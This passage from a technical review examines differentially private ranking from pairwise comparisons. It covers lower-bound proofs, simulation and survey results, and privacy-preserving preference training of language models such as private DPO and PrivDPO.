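Substituting for D gives a minimum gap of order log m/(mqε). This short version treats D as fixed. In the full proof, Cai and colleagues use the fact that the number of changes exceeds ten times its average with probability at most 1/10. They also hide several items at once to cover methods allowed a few mistakes. The non-private version of Fano's inequality gives the sampling term.

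The private version of Assouad's method sets each of the d unknown weights to +Δ or −Δ, which gives 2^d possible weight vectors. Each wrong sign adds a squared error of order Δ², so if privacy hides each sign, the total squared error is at least of order dΔ². The proof then uses the largest Δ at which flipping one sign changes only about 1/ε answers.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a lower bound for central label privacy by giving all N comparisons the same feature difference x, with entries no larger than 1, and setting each of the d parameter entries to Δ or −Δ. Flipping the sign of one entry changes about NΔ answers. An ε-private estimator cannot reliably detect a change of about 1/ε answers, so Δ can be about 1/(εN), and the ℓ2 error is at least of order √d/(εN).

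Under local privacy, the proof bounds how much information each randomised answer can carry. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, when ε is small, randomisation at level ε multiplies the information that separates two worlds by at most about (e^ε − 1)². If the predicted score gaps in two worlds differ by Δ, then N randomised answers carry at most about N(e^ε − 1)²Δ² units of information.

A result from coding theory guarantees at least e^(d/32) possible parameter vectors that differ from each other by about Δ. Identifying the true one requires information of order d. Setting the information bound N(e^ε − 1)²Δ² equal to d and solving for Δ gives the lower bound under local differential privacy, (1/(e^ε − 1))√(d/N).

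### The score attack

Another lower-bound method doesn't require a list of candidate parameter values. *Score Attack*, by Cai and colleagues, applies it to the total squared error of Bradley-Terry scores when the unit of privacy is one comparison. A later ranking paper by Cai and colleagues adapts it to the error of a single item.

Let M_i be the published score of item i. For each comparison of i with j, compute

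A_ij = (M_i − θ_i)(y_ij − σ(θ_i − θ_j)),

where y_ij is 1 if i won and 0 otherwise. The second bracket measures how surprising the answer was. If A_ij tends to be positive, surprising wins for i go with a published score that is too high, so the output carries a trace of that answer.

Privacy keeps this trace small. If someone replaces the answer with a fresh random one before the method runs, the published score is independent of the original answer, and A_ij averages to zero. Differential privacy ensures that the replacement hardly changes the output, so the average of A_ij without the replacement can't be far above zero. Item i has about mq comparisons, and the sum of these averages over them is at most 4mqε times the average size of the error in M_i, plus small terms that involve δ and 1/m.

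Accuracy, by contrast, requires that the expected total of the A_ij not be too small. The surprises in all of item i's comparisons add up to the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ_i, so the expected total of the A_ij equals the rate at which the average published score changes with θ_i. This rate is 1 for an unbiased method. For a method with a small worst-case error, it must be at least ½ when averaged over a suitable spread of true scores.

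Combining the two limits gives 4mqε × error ≥ ½, so the error is at least about 1/(8mqε).

For 300 items at q = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.0004. Noise of scale 2 in the objective shifts a nearly average score by about 0.027, 64 times as much. The proof shows how the error depends on m, q and ε, but its constant is far too small to help choose ε. The bound also lacks the factor log m, which comes from the private Fano argument.

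### Where the theory is loose

The upper bounds of Chowdhury and colleagues contain the factor 1/γ = 2 + e^(2GB) + e^(−2GB), where 2GB is the largest score gap the model allows. This factor is about 10 at GB = 1, 57 at GB = 2 and 22,000 at GB = 5. Their lower bounds don't contain it, because the proofs use problem instances with scores close to zero, where answers are most informative.

They suggest that self-concordance, a property of the logistic loss that limits how fast its curvature changes, might give a milder dependence. Under local privacy, though, part of the factor is unavoidable. For a single pair at ε = 1, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 13 times as large at a true gap of 4 as at 0. Without privacy, it is less than four times as large. A better proof could avoid applying the worst pair's factor to every pair, but the gaps in lopsided pairs would still be hard to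 estimate.

For central label privacy, the upper and lower bounds on the length of the error differ by a factor of order d, a gap that Chowdhury and colleagues leave open. The lower bound appears to be the loose one, because its proof uses the same x for every comparison, while the upper bound assumes features that vary in every direction.

Suppose instead that the comparisons divide evenly among d perpendicular directions, each with feature differences of length G. Only N/d answers now depend on any one weight, so flipping its sign changes about GNΔ/d answers. Δ can then be d/(GεN), and the same Assouad argument gives an error of order

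√d × d/(GεN) = d^1.5/(GεN).

This matches the upper bound except for the factors 1/γ and √log(1/δ). With G = √d, the evenly spread design gives a squared lower bound that grows as d² under label privacy, which removes a supposed advantage of protecting only the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues, also taking G = √d, credit that advantage for the difference between their squared lower bound, which grows as d, and one from *Score Attack* that grows as d².

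Their upper and lower bounds also don't match when error is measured on predicted score differences. The privacy term shrinks only as 1/√(εN) in the upper bound, but as 1/(εN) in the lower bound.

The fixed-list bounds have a different weakness, which is that they cover a narrow range of ε. The score estimate of Cai and colleagues has a proven rate only for ε between c/√(log m) and 1, where c is a constant. If c = 1, the range for 300 items starts at 0.42, so it excludes the crossing point of 0.14. The range would include ε = 0.1 only with more than e^100 items. The estimate is private for any ε, but its error rate is proven only within this range. The theorem for noisy win counts holds for any ε, so the counts are the safer choice when privacy must be strong.

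This restriction comes from how the proof bounds the error for the worst item. The proof replaces all of one item's results with their expected values, so that the new fit doesn't depend on the randomness in those results, and then tracks both fits through every step of gradient descent. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* uses a more direct argument, which removes an item's comparisons and compares the final estimates with and without them.

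The matching lower bounds also require a very small δ. For 300 items and one tolerated mistake, the private Fano theorem requires δ below about 10^(−26) at ε = 1. The score attack allows δ up to about 1/m, but its bound is smaller by a factor of log m. At an ordinary value such as δ = 0.00001, these proofs therefore leave a logarithmic gap, and a method could still use δ to reduce the error slightly.

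Finally, the person-level theorems assume that everyone gives the same fixed number of answers, k. The constant in the lower bound decreases as 1/k, but the constant in the upper bound doesn't decrease. This matters little when people give five answers each, but the two bounds are far apart when annotators give hundreds.

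## What the noise does to a ranking in simulations and surveys

An error rate without its constants doesn't show how many items a private survey will rank incorrectly. Researchers have measured this in simulations and in a few real surveys, but they know the true scores only in the simulations.

### Errors in the learned scores

Chowdhury and colleagues simulated the model in which rewards depend on features. They drew the true weights and the features of every response from a standard normal distribution, generated between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and repeated each size 100 times. With d = 5 and ε at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, they compared an ordinary fit, a fit with a noisy objective, and the one-pass method on randomised answers, which is the local method. All three methods' errors fell as the number of comparisons grew. The local method had the largest error and the ordinary fit the smallest,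 as theory predicts.

That order is more reliable than the size of the gaps between the methods. All three used an untuned learning rate of 0.1, so at ε = 0.1 the local method's average step was one twentieth of the normal length. Some of its extra error may come from these short steps.

The central method also had to meet only a weak privacy requirement. Its δ was 0.001, which is ten times 1/N for the largest datasets, but δ should be far below 1/N. Lowering δ to 0.00001 would raise the noise by about 25% at ε = 1.

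For fixed lists, Xu and colleagues drew scores evenly between −1 and 1, let people choose levels between 1 and 5, and had each person answer about half of the possible questions. With 10 items, the error for the worst item averaged 0.216 with 100 people and 0.105 with 400. With 30 items, the errors were 0.155 and 0.076, but each person also answered about 218 questions instead of 22. Quadrupling the number of people roughly halved the error for both list lengths, which fits the predicted rate of 1/√U.

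They also tested how quickly privacy can be strengthened as a survey grows. With 30 items, they raised the number of people from 100 to 400 and lowered ε at three rates. When ε fell in proportion to 1/√(mU), the worst-item error fell slightly, from 0.198 to 0.171. When ε fell more slowly, by a factor of log²(mU), the error dropped from 0.173 to 0.113. When ε fell faster by the same factor, the error rose from 0.249 to 0.311, so the extra people didn't make up for the extra noise.

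Another of their simulations compares ways to handle the noise, with 150 to 400 people, 10 to 30 items and privacy levels between 0.2 and 2. The table also includes their survey of 60 people about ten cars, for which they drew the privacy levels at random 200 times. An ordering error of 0 means that a ranking matches the reference ranking exactly.

| Method | Worst score error, simulation | Ordering error, simulation | Ordering error, cars |
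|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased answers, weighted by privacy level | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.0757 |
| Randomised answers, uncorrected fit | 0.611 | – | 0.0841 |
| Randomised answers, win counts | – | 0.037 | 0.0859 |
| Laplace noise on each answer | 0.485 | – | 0.1198 |

The uncorrected fit gives the least accurate scores but ranks the items fairly well. At these privacy levels, randomisation roughly halves the gaps between scores, so the estimate for an item with a true score near 1 is off by about half a point even with unlimited data.

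Unlike random flipping, Laplace noise doesn't bias the answers. But at ε = 0.2 the noise on a single answer has a standard deviation of about 7, while a flipped answer counts for at most one win. A few people with strict privacy settings can therefore scramble a ranking built from answers with Laplace noise.

### Why ε = 2.5 looked like a good choice

Cai and colleagues simulated the central setting. A quarter of their items had a strength of 1, and the rest had strengths between 0.2 and 0.7. They varied the number of items, the share of pairs compared and ε, and measured the errors in the scores and the share of the top quarter that each method missed. As the number of items grew, errors fell under comparison-level privacy with every pair compared once, but rose under person-level privacy with 1,000 people giving five answers each.

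The errors at ε = 2.5 were usually much closer to the non-private errors than to those at ε = 1. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest 2.5 as a promising balance between privacy and accuracy. They note that this is smaller than or comparable with values used by Apple, LinkedIn and the US Census Bureau, though they warn that values of ε from different applications aren't directly comparable.

The noise scale explains much of this result. With 300 items and every pair compared once, chance alone gives a top item's win total a standard deviation of about 8. Adding noise of scale 8/ε to the objective has the same effect on the order as adding it to the win totals. The combined standard deviation falls from about 14 at ε = 1 to about 9 at ε = 2.5, so most of the damage disappears as ε rises over that range.

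Noisy win counts use a scale of 2/ε, so they reach the same noise level at ε = 0.625. A survey office that only needs a ranking could therefore offer a guarantee four times as strict, in terms of ε, at the same accuracy. The turning point also moves to a smaller ε when there are more comparisons per item.

### Two student surveys

Cai and colleagues also tested person-level privacy on two real surveys. In one, 303 students each answered 15 questions comparing six European universities as places to spend a semester abroad. The other was the immigration survey, with 98 students and four statements. The true orders are unknown, so Cai and colleagues measured how far items moved, on average, from their places in the non-private ranking. The private rankings stayed close to the non-private ones, and the differences grew as ε fell.

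This is encouraging, but both lists are very short, so even a completely random order would move each university by only 1.9 places on average and each statement by 1.25. For the statements, an average difference of half a place is 40% of what a random order would produce.

The surveys also have many answers per item. Each university took part in about 1,515 comparisons. Protecting all of a student's answers at ε = 1 requires adding noise of scale 18 to the win totals, which is a standard deviation of 25 wins, or 1.7% of the comparisons. Each statement took part in at most 294 comparisons, and the noise required is about 4% of that number. The general formula for the noisy objective gives much larger figures, 11% for the universities and 23% for the statements.

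Using the non-private ranking as the reference ignores sampling error. If two universities are nearly tied, another group of students might rank them in the opposite order, but a reversal in this test counts as damage from privacy. A private method also loses no points for reproducing a mistake in the original ranking. The results therefore measure how much the noise changes a ranking, not whether the private ranking is right.

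### Do counts or fitted models rank better?

Cai and colleagues found that noisy win counts generally identify the top items better than a private model fit. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, both in simulations and in the car survey. The two groups used different kinds of noise, error measures, privacy budgets, penalties and comparison designs, any of which might explain the disagreement.

When people compare every pair equally often, a fit with any quadratic penalty ranks the items by their win totals, just as counting does. If the two methods give different rankings on such data, they must have used different totals.

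In the simulations by Cai and colleagues, they did. The noise scale in their algorithm for the fit is 8/ε, four times the scale for counts. In their design with 300 items and every pair compared once, a direct calculation at ε = 1 gives these expected mistakes:

| Noise on the win totals | Top items missed, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| None | about 2 |
| Scale 2, as for counts | about 3 |
| Scale 8, as for the fit | about 9 |

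The difference in noise is enough for the counts to outperform the fit. This difference is larger in the person-level simulations, where the noise scale is 40/ε for the fit and 5/ε for the counts. However, the counts need a scale of 10/ε to provide the stated privacy guarantee, so part of their advantage comes from adding too little noise.

Cai and colleagues report that counts beat the fit even when there is no privacy noise and every pair is compared once. This is puzzling, because the two rankings should then be identical apart from ties. Ties might be the cause, since the true top items come first in the simulated list and a program that breaks ties by position would favour them. The solver might also have stopped too early. Either way, this result isn't evidence that counting extracts more information from the answers.

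Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same randomised answers, so the fit did not have that disadvantage. If everyone in the car survey answered all 45 questions, as the dataset's description suggests, the uncorrected fit and the counts should give the same order. Their errors, 0.0841 and 0.0859, differ by half a standard error. The Bradley-Terry model by itself therefore does not improve the ranking of the cars.

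The improvement to 0.0757 comes from giving less weight to people with strict privacy settings. A debiased answer can be written as z = ½ + (ỹ − ½)/r, where ỹ is the reported answer, and Xu and colleagues weight it in proportion to r². Multiplying the two gives rỹ plus a constant that is the same for every car. The fit therefore ranks the cars by this total:

Σ_l r_l × (wins for the car in person l's reported answers).

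A survey office could compute this in a spreadsheet and get the same order without fitting a model. Xu and colleagues compared their method only with unweighted counts, so the car survey shows that weighting helps, but not that models do better than counts.

The gain is also modest. If the ordering error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, the weighted method gets 3.4 of the 45 pairs wrong and the counts get 3.9 wrong. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00006 for the difference. But their 200 repetitions all use the same 60 people with fresh privacy noise, so the p-value shows only that the gain isn't due to chance in the noise, not that another group of people would produce the same gain.

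Their simulations show a larger gap, with ordering errors of 0.022 and 0.037, and weighting explains only part of it. With levels spread evenly between 0.2 and 2, weighting helps about as much as having 17% more data, which should lower the ordering error by roughly 8%, but the actual reduction is 41%.

Missing comparisons probably account for much of the rest. If people skip half the pairs at random, as in several of the other simulations, raw counts favor items that happen to be compared more often, while the fit adjusts for this. For evenly matched items, the uneven number of comparisons raises the variance of a raw count by half. Together with weighting, this effect would make the fit's ordering error about 24% lower than that of raw counts, which leaves part of the gap unexplained.

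The same effect should appear in the central setting. With 300 items and a quarter of the pairs compared, the fit has less sampling error than raw counts but four times the privacy noise. For an average item, the two methods have equal total error at an ε of about 3, so counts should be more accurate throughout the range of private settings that Cai and colleagues tested, and the fit should be more accurate without privacy.

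The fit would keep its advantage there even with a strong penalty. As the penalty grows, the fit comes close to ranking items by wins minus losses, which corrects for most of the random variation in how many comparisons each item gets.

The choice of error measure is a weaker explanation. Cai and colleagues checked only which items were placed in the top quarter, and their design leaves a clear gap between that quarter and the rest. Xu and colleagues scored the entire order, including close neighbours. In their simulations with 10 items and 100 people, widening the gap between neighbours from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the ordering error from 0.167 to 0.037. The measure therefore has a large effect on the size of the errors, but when two methods rank by the same totals and differ only in the amount of noise, the noisier one should do worse on both measures.

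Both papers include designs with complete comparisons, so the existing data can separate the effects of noise scale and weighting from the effect of model choice. Separating weighting from missing pairs in the simulations by Xu and colleagues would require adding weighted counts to them. For the central setting, the equivalent test is to fit the model to the same noisy win totals that the counting method uses, with public pairs.

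Neither group tested systematically uneven comparisons, such as when strong items mostly face other strong items. A model should help most in those cases, since raw counts don't account for the strength of the opponents.

### Longer lists and language models

*Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* has the largest experiments, which test confidence intervals on lists of up to 1,400 items. The method adds noise of scale 8.1/ε to the objective and uses a penalty of 4/ε. Each simulation compares a random share of the pairs once and is repeated 500 times.

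At ε = 1, ordinary 95% intervals, which allow only for sampling error, contained the true value in 71% to 76% of runs. The corrected intervals add back the estimated shrinkage from the penalty and widen to allow for the Laplace noise, which raised coverage to between 93% and 96%. Computing them uses no extra privacy budget if the share of pairs compared is public.

The corrected intervals also show the cost of privacy in a form that a survey office can use. These are the average lengths of the interval for one item's score, with 40% of pairs compared:

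| | No privacy | ε = 2.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 items | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At ε = 1, privacy more than doubles the length of the interval for 500 items. Most of the increase comes from hiding which pairs people compared. If the pairs were public, noise of scale 2 would be enough, and the interval would be only about 11% longer than without privacy.

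Exact ranks are uncertain even without privacy. With 1,400 items and 60% of pairs compared, the interval for the fifth-place item's rank averaged 1.7 to 7.3 without privacy and 1.7 to 7.8 at ε = 1. Privacy widened the interval more in a shorter list. With 600 items, the interval for the eighth-place item grew from 3.2–10.0 to 2.6–12.7.

The same paper ranks 99 language models by their creative writing. For every pair of models, each wrote a new scene based on *Hamlet* in which Claudius is innocent of the king's death, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better scene. The experiment then drew 60% or 80% of these comparisons at random, 500 times for each percentage, and tested whether the evidence was strong enough to exclude a model from the top ten.

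| Share of runs that excluded the model, with 80% of pairs | No privacy | ε = 5 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 98% | 87% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 15% |

Without privacy, DeepSeek-V3.1 was clearly outside the top ten, but at ε = 1 the test often failed to exclude it. Kimi-K2 was borderline, and privacy noise made the test exclude it more often. For a publisher screening models, stronger privacy would mean reviewing more weak models and occasionally excluding a good one.

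The non-private column leaves out the runs in which the ordinary fit had no finite solution, which were 118 of 500 runs with 80% of pairs and 267 of 500 with 60%. The private fits always had a finite solution because of the penalty. The experiment began with 100 models and dropped one that had lost every comparison. The privacy guarantee covers each fit on the remaining 99, but not the decision to drop that model.

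This is a more realistic test than simulated scores, since real judgements needn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the judge was a machine, so the data had no human preferences to protect and no variation between people. The random sampling also gave every pair the same chance of being compared. The paper leaves uneven designs and person-level privacy for future work.

### How much privacy the car survey gave each person

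In the car survey, ε averaged about 1.6 per answer, which adds up to 72 for a person who answered all 45 questions. The ordering errors of 8% to 12% therefore came with almost no privacy guarantee for a person's overall taste in cars.

Suppose the survey instead had to guarantee each person a total of ε = 1. Each car took part in 540 comparisons. If each phone split this budget evenly over its 45 answers, the noise in a car's corrected win total would have a standard deviation of about 1,050, nearly twice the number of comparisons. The ranking would be close to random, even for the best and worst cars.

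A trusted office would do much better, though 60 people is still a small survey. One person can change the ten win totals by at most 50 in all, so the office needs to add Laplace noise of scale 50 to each total, which has a standard deviation of 71 wins. With that much noise, the office could tell a clear favourite from a clear loser, but not two cars next to each other in the ranking. With 6,000 people, the same standard deviation would be about 0.13% of each car's comparisons.

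## Private preferences in language-model training

A survey office can stop once it has the scores, but a developer still has to use the rewards to train a language model to write better responses, and noise can enter at each additional step.

The usual goal is a policy π, a rule that gives every possible response a probability, whose responses earn high rewards without straying far from the reference model π₀, usually the model before preference training. The value of a policy is

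V(π) = average of r(s,a) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and a larger η lets it move further. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward:

π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) e^(η r(s,a)) / Z(s),

with Z(s) chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose π₀ gives two responses equal probability and people prefer the first 80% of the time, a reward gap of log 4. The best policy then writes the first response 67% of the time at η = 0.5, 80% at η = 1 and 94% at η = 2.

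Nobody can compute Z(s) for long texts, so developers approximate π*. PPO does this by trial and error against a reward model. DPO solves the formula for the reward, which gives r = (1/η) log(π/π₀) + (1/η) log Z(s), and substitutes it into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Both responses share the same Z(s), so it cancels. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(u), with

u = (1/η) [log(π(a_w|s)/π₀(a_w|s)) − log(π(a_l|s)/π₀(a_l|s))],

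where a_w is the response that won and a_l the one that lost. DPO is therefore a Bradley-Terry fit in which the language model itself supplies the rewards.

### Noise at every stage

An early private version adds noise everywhere. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained GPT-2 models to summarise Reddit posts in three stages, each with noisy gradients at the same ε:

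1. Fine-tune the model on 100,000 posts with reference summaries.
2. Fit a reward model to 179,000 human comparisons of summaries.
3. Run PPO on 200,000 further posts, scoring the summaries with that reward model.

The three datasets don't overlap. If each person contributes to only one of them, the whole pipeline has the same ε as a single stage. If someone contributes one record to each, basic composition gives that person a guarantee of 3ε.

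Adding noise only in the last stage, PPO, would not be enough to protect the comparisons, even though the developer releases only the final model. Changing one comparison changes the reward model, and through it every gradient in the PPO stage, but the noise in that stage is scaled to hide only one post. PPO usually takes several passes over each batch, which complicates the privacy calculation, so Wu, Inan and colleagues take only one.

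The table gives the average reward before and after PPO, as scored by a reward model trained without noise.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 1.14 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

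At ε = 1, preference training made all three models worse. With weaker privacy it helped, but by only 0.05 to 0.63, compared with 0.90 to 1.06 without privacy. The largest model also did worse as ε rose from 2 to 8, even though less noise should have helped. Wu, Inan and colleagues say that more tuning is needed to understand this, so single entries in the table are weak evidence. They also set δ to one over the size of the dataset, which is uncomfortably large, though they note that a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

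Their best-known result is on a different task, writing positive film reviews, where GPT-2 Large achieved an average reward of 3.20 at ε = 4, against 3.32 without privacy. A public sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so the experiment involved no human preferences, but it shows that noisy policy training can work when the reward is good and the task is easy.

### Noise on the reward alone

Cho and Sun spend the whole privacy budget on the reward model:

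1. Freeze a public language model and use its final hidden layer as the features φ(s,a).
2. Fit the linear reward φ(s,a)·θ to all the comparisons with noisy gradients, at the target ε and δ.
3. For a new prompt, use the formula for π* with the private reward if Z(s) is computable. Otherwise, sample several responses from the public model and return the one with the highest private reward.

The sampling rule in step 3 is called best-of-N selection (N here counts candidates, not comparisons). It uses the training data only through θ, so it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. A developer could also run PPO against the private reward under the same guarantee, but only with prompts from outside the private dataset, because using the private prompts again would be a second release.

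Best-of-N can't move far from the public model. A response can be chosen only if it is among the candidates, so with 32 candidates no response becomes more than 32 times as likely as before. Heavy noise may lead to a poor choice, but still one that the public model would write. The drawback is that the model has to write 32 responses to deliver one.

In an example from Cho and Sun, a user asks for a chief executive's phone number, a public model writes candidate responses, and a private reward model selects one. With 2 or 4 candidates, the reward model selected a made-up number. With 8, 16 or 32, it selected a refusal, which the human preference data favour. The reward model can select a refusal only if the public model has written one.

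### Are reward gradients better behaved?

The main argument for this design, mentioned earlier, is that gradients have a fixed limit of 2G for a linear reward but no such limit in policy training. The DPO gradient for one comparison is

−(1/η)(1 − σ(u)) [∇log π(a_w|s) − ∇log π(a_l|s)].

Cho and Sun argue that ∇log π can grow without limit as π approaches zero, because it equals ∇π/π. PPO's gradient contains the same term. PPO's clipping rule limits how much the objective rewards a change in probability, but it does not limit the gradient's norm. Private training must therefore scale down many policy gradients, which biases the fit.

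In deep networks, the gradient of a response's log-probability has no fixed limit. A small probability π isn't enough to make this gradient large, because ∇π shrinks along with π. For a single token (a word or part of a word), the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has norm at most √2, however unlikely the token. Large gradients come from summing over hundreds of tokens and backpropagating through many layers. The gradient of a reward model whose layers are all trainable has no fixed limit either.

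If the policy can only reweight responses using the same frozen features, so that π(a|s) is proportional to π₀(a|s)e^(φ(s,a)·w), then u = x·w/η and the DPO loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with θ = w/η. In this case, private DPO and private reward learning are the same problem, and DPO gradients have norm at most 2G/η. The advantage of the reward-only design therefore comes from training a small linear layer on frozen features. Learning a reward first makes this easy to arrange, but it doesn't itself limit the gradients.

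### How much value the noise costs

The formula for π* gives an exact expression for the value lost by using another policy:

V(π*) − V(π) = KL(π ‖ π*)/η.

For small errors, this loss is proportional to the square of the error in the reward. In the example with two responses and η = 1, underestimating the gap by 0.4 lowers the value by 0.015, while underestimating it by 0.2 lowers the value by 0.0035.

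Squaring the error of a private reward fit leads to the bound that Cho and Sun prove. Up to logarithms, the loss in value is at most of order

ηd/N + ηd/(N²ε²).

The first term is sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. The proof assumes that no policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as π₀ does. For fixed η, they also prove that every private method has a worst-case loss of at least order

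max{ d/N, min(1/(Nε), d/(N²ε²)) }.

The proof compares two cases that differ only in the best response to one rare prompt. Few records contain that prompt, and privacy limits how much each of them can change the output.

The logarithms in the proof increase the number of comparisons needed before the privacy term in the upper bound falls to the size of the other term. Without them, the two terms are equal at N = 1/ε², a single comparison at ε = 1, so privacy appears to add little error. At N = 32,000 and δ = 0.00001, the logarithms multiply the privacy term by about 5,500. When they are included, the terms are equal at roughly 5,000 comparisons for ε = 1 and 20,000 for ε = 0.5, before counting any other constants.

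The privacy term also depends on d through a factor 1/λ, where λ measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction in which they vary least. Cho and Sun treat λ as a constant, but if feature differences have length at most 2G, their squared length is at most 4G² and is split across d directions, so λ can't exceed 4G²/d. The privacy term therefore grows at least as fast as d², rather than d.

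The same limit on λ makes the theorem's minimum sample size at least 8d log d. For the 2,048 features in the language-model experiment, that is about 125,000 comparisons, but the experiment used 32,000. The theorem also covers the exact policy π* computed with the private reward, not best-of-N selection. Privacy dominates and the two bounds match only when N is between d/ε and 1/ε², a range that exists only if ε is below 1/d, or about 0.0005 here. The theory explains why the loss from privacy shrinks as data accumulate, but it is little help in estimating the loss in this experiment.

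The error rates for private reward estimation help decide whether a pipeline with two private stages should split its data or its privacy budget ε. Fitting the reward model on half the comparisons doubles the sampling term of the error and quadruples the privacy term. Fitting it on all the comparisons with half of ε also quadruples the privacy term but leaves the sampling term unchanged. By these rates, splitting the budget is better for the reward model.

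### Simulations and the HH-RLHF test

Cho and Sun compared their design with private DPO and with a pipeline that splits the data between a private reward model and a private policy update. In simulations with seven features and ε = 1, they counted how often the trained policy had a lower value than the reference model it started from.

| η | N | Noise on reward only | Private DPO | Noise at both stages |
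|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Adding noise only to the reward was the most reliable choice with 1,000 comparisons, but with 100 it usually produced a policy worse than no training, and private DPO was much safer at η = 2. The reward model helps protect the policy from the noise only when there are enough data to learn a decent reward.

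Private DPO's strong dependence on η may come partly from the training settings. In the simple case above, the implied reward weights are w/η. If a short training run leaves about the same amount of noise in w at every η, the reward noise is twice as large at η = 0.5 as at η = 1, and half as large at η = 2. Cho and Sun tried other clipping limits at η = 0.5, but raising the limit made private DPO worse.

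The language-model test used Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Training used 32,000 comparisons and testing used 8,000, with record-level privacy and δ = 0.00001 for every method. The paper's reward model had 2,049 trainable weights, while the rival methods trained 102,400 in small matrices added to the model's last block. Each score is the share of test pairs in which the method rated the preferred reply higher, averaged over three runs.

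| ε | Noise on reward only | Private DPO | Noise at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

The methods are compared here at the same unit and ε, but they are scored differently. The reward model rates replies by reward, while the other two methods rate them by raw log-probability, which tends to be lower for longer replies. DPO instead measures the change in log-probability from the reference model. Suppose the reference gives the preferred reply a log-probability of −80 and the other −60, and training moves these to −76 and −63. DPO has learned the right preference, but this test counts the pair as a mistake because −76 is still below −63. Much of the gap of six or seven points may therefore come from the difference in scoring.

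The table also has no non-private row, so it doesn't show how much privacy reduces accuracy. The reward model's accuracy rises by less than one point when ε goes from 0.5 to 2, which suggests that the frozen features limit it more than the noise does. Best-of-N selection appears only in the phone-number example, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the final responses are better.

### Noisy gradients in DPO

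Adding noise directly to DPO avoids a separate reward model. Chen, Tang and colleagues do this in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) for GPT-2, an 8-billion-weight Llama model and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, with ε from 1 to 10. They replace plain gradient steps with a private form of AdamW, the optimiser most developers use for language models. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Noise inflates this measure, so the private form subtracts the noise's expected contribution. They report that this optimiser with DPO improves alignment quality by up to 15% over existing methods at ε between 2 and 5, as judged by a public reward model on 300 prompts.

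The privacy level behind those figures is unclear. The printed algorithm averages the gradients over a batch of 256 records and then clips the average, rather than clipping each record's gradient first. This can still be private, because one record can change the clipped average by at most 2C, where C is the clipping limit. But the noise must then mask a change as large as the whole signal. For a total of ε = 3 over three passes, the noise on each weight would need a standard deviation about ten times the maximum length of the entire clipped gradient. A model could hardly learn with that much noise, so the experiments probably used something else.

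The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of how it calculates ε. In one, it adds up the privacy loss of the three passes because the sampling method rules out a tighter calculation, and in the other, it uses that tighter calculation. The claimed gain may well reflect a better optimiser, but the paper's ε values shouldn't be compared with those in other work.

Jiang and colleagues ran a clearer test of record-level DPO as a baseline for their own method. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the full 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, using noisy gradients at ε = 16. The trained model's implied rewards favoured the preferred reply in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without privacy. Changing the clipping limit by factors of ten didn't clearly help, and training took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

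Much of this is due to the number of weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.37 on each of about 3 billion weights, so its total length was about 20,000. The sum of a batch of 64 clipped gradients has a length of at most 64.

### PrivDPO: noise along one direction

Jiang and colleagues protect only the answer, which needs far less noise. Flipping an answer swaps a_w and a_l. For a given prompt and pair of responses, both possible gradients lie on the same line, along

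v = ∇log π(a_w|s) − ∇log π(a_l|s).

The gradient is −ψv/η, where ψ = 1 − σ(u) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. If the answer flips, ψ − 1 replaces ψ and nothing else changes. Their method, PrivDPO, therefore randomises only this one number. It uses

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) otherwise.

Flipping the true answer gives the same two values with their probabilities swapped, so the ratio of the probabilities is e^ε and the step is ε-private with δ = 0. The expected value is ψ, so the noise doesn't bias the gradient. The program multiplies each comparison's loss by a random weight, which may be negative. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each record, so the method works with standard software for very large models.

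This is another form of the corrected loss from randomised response. For a pair in which the first response won, replacing the answer with its debiased value z gives the corrected gradient (σ(u) − z)v/η, where z is e^ε/(e^ε − 1) if the report is true and −1/(e^ε − 1) if it is false. Since σ(u) = 1 − ψ, these two cases give PrivDPO's two values.

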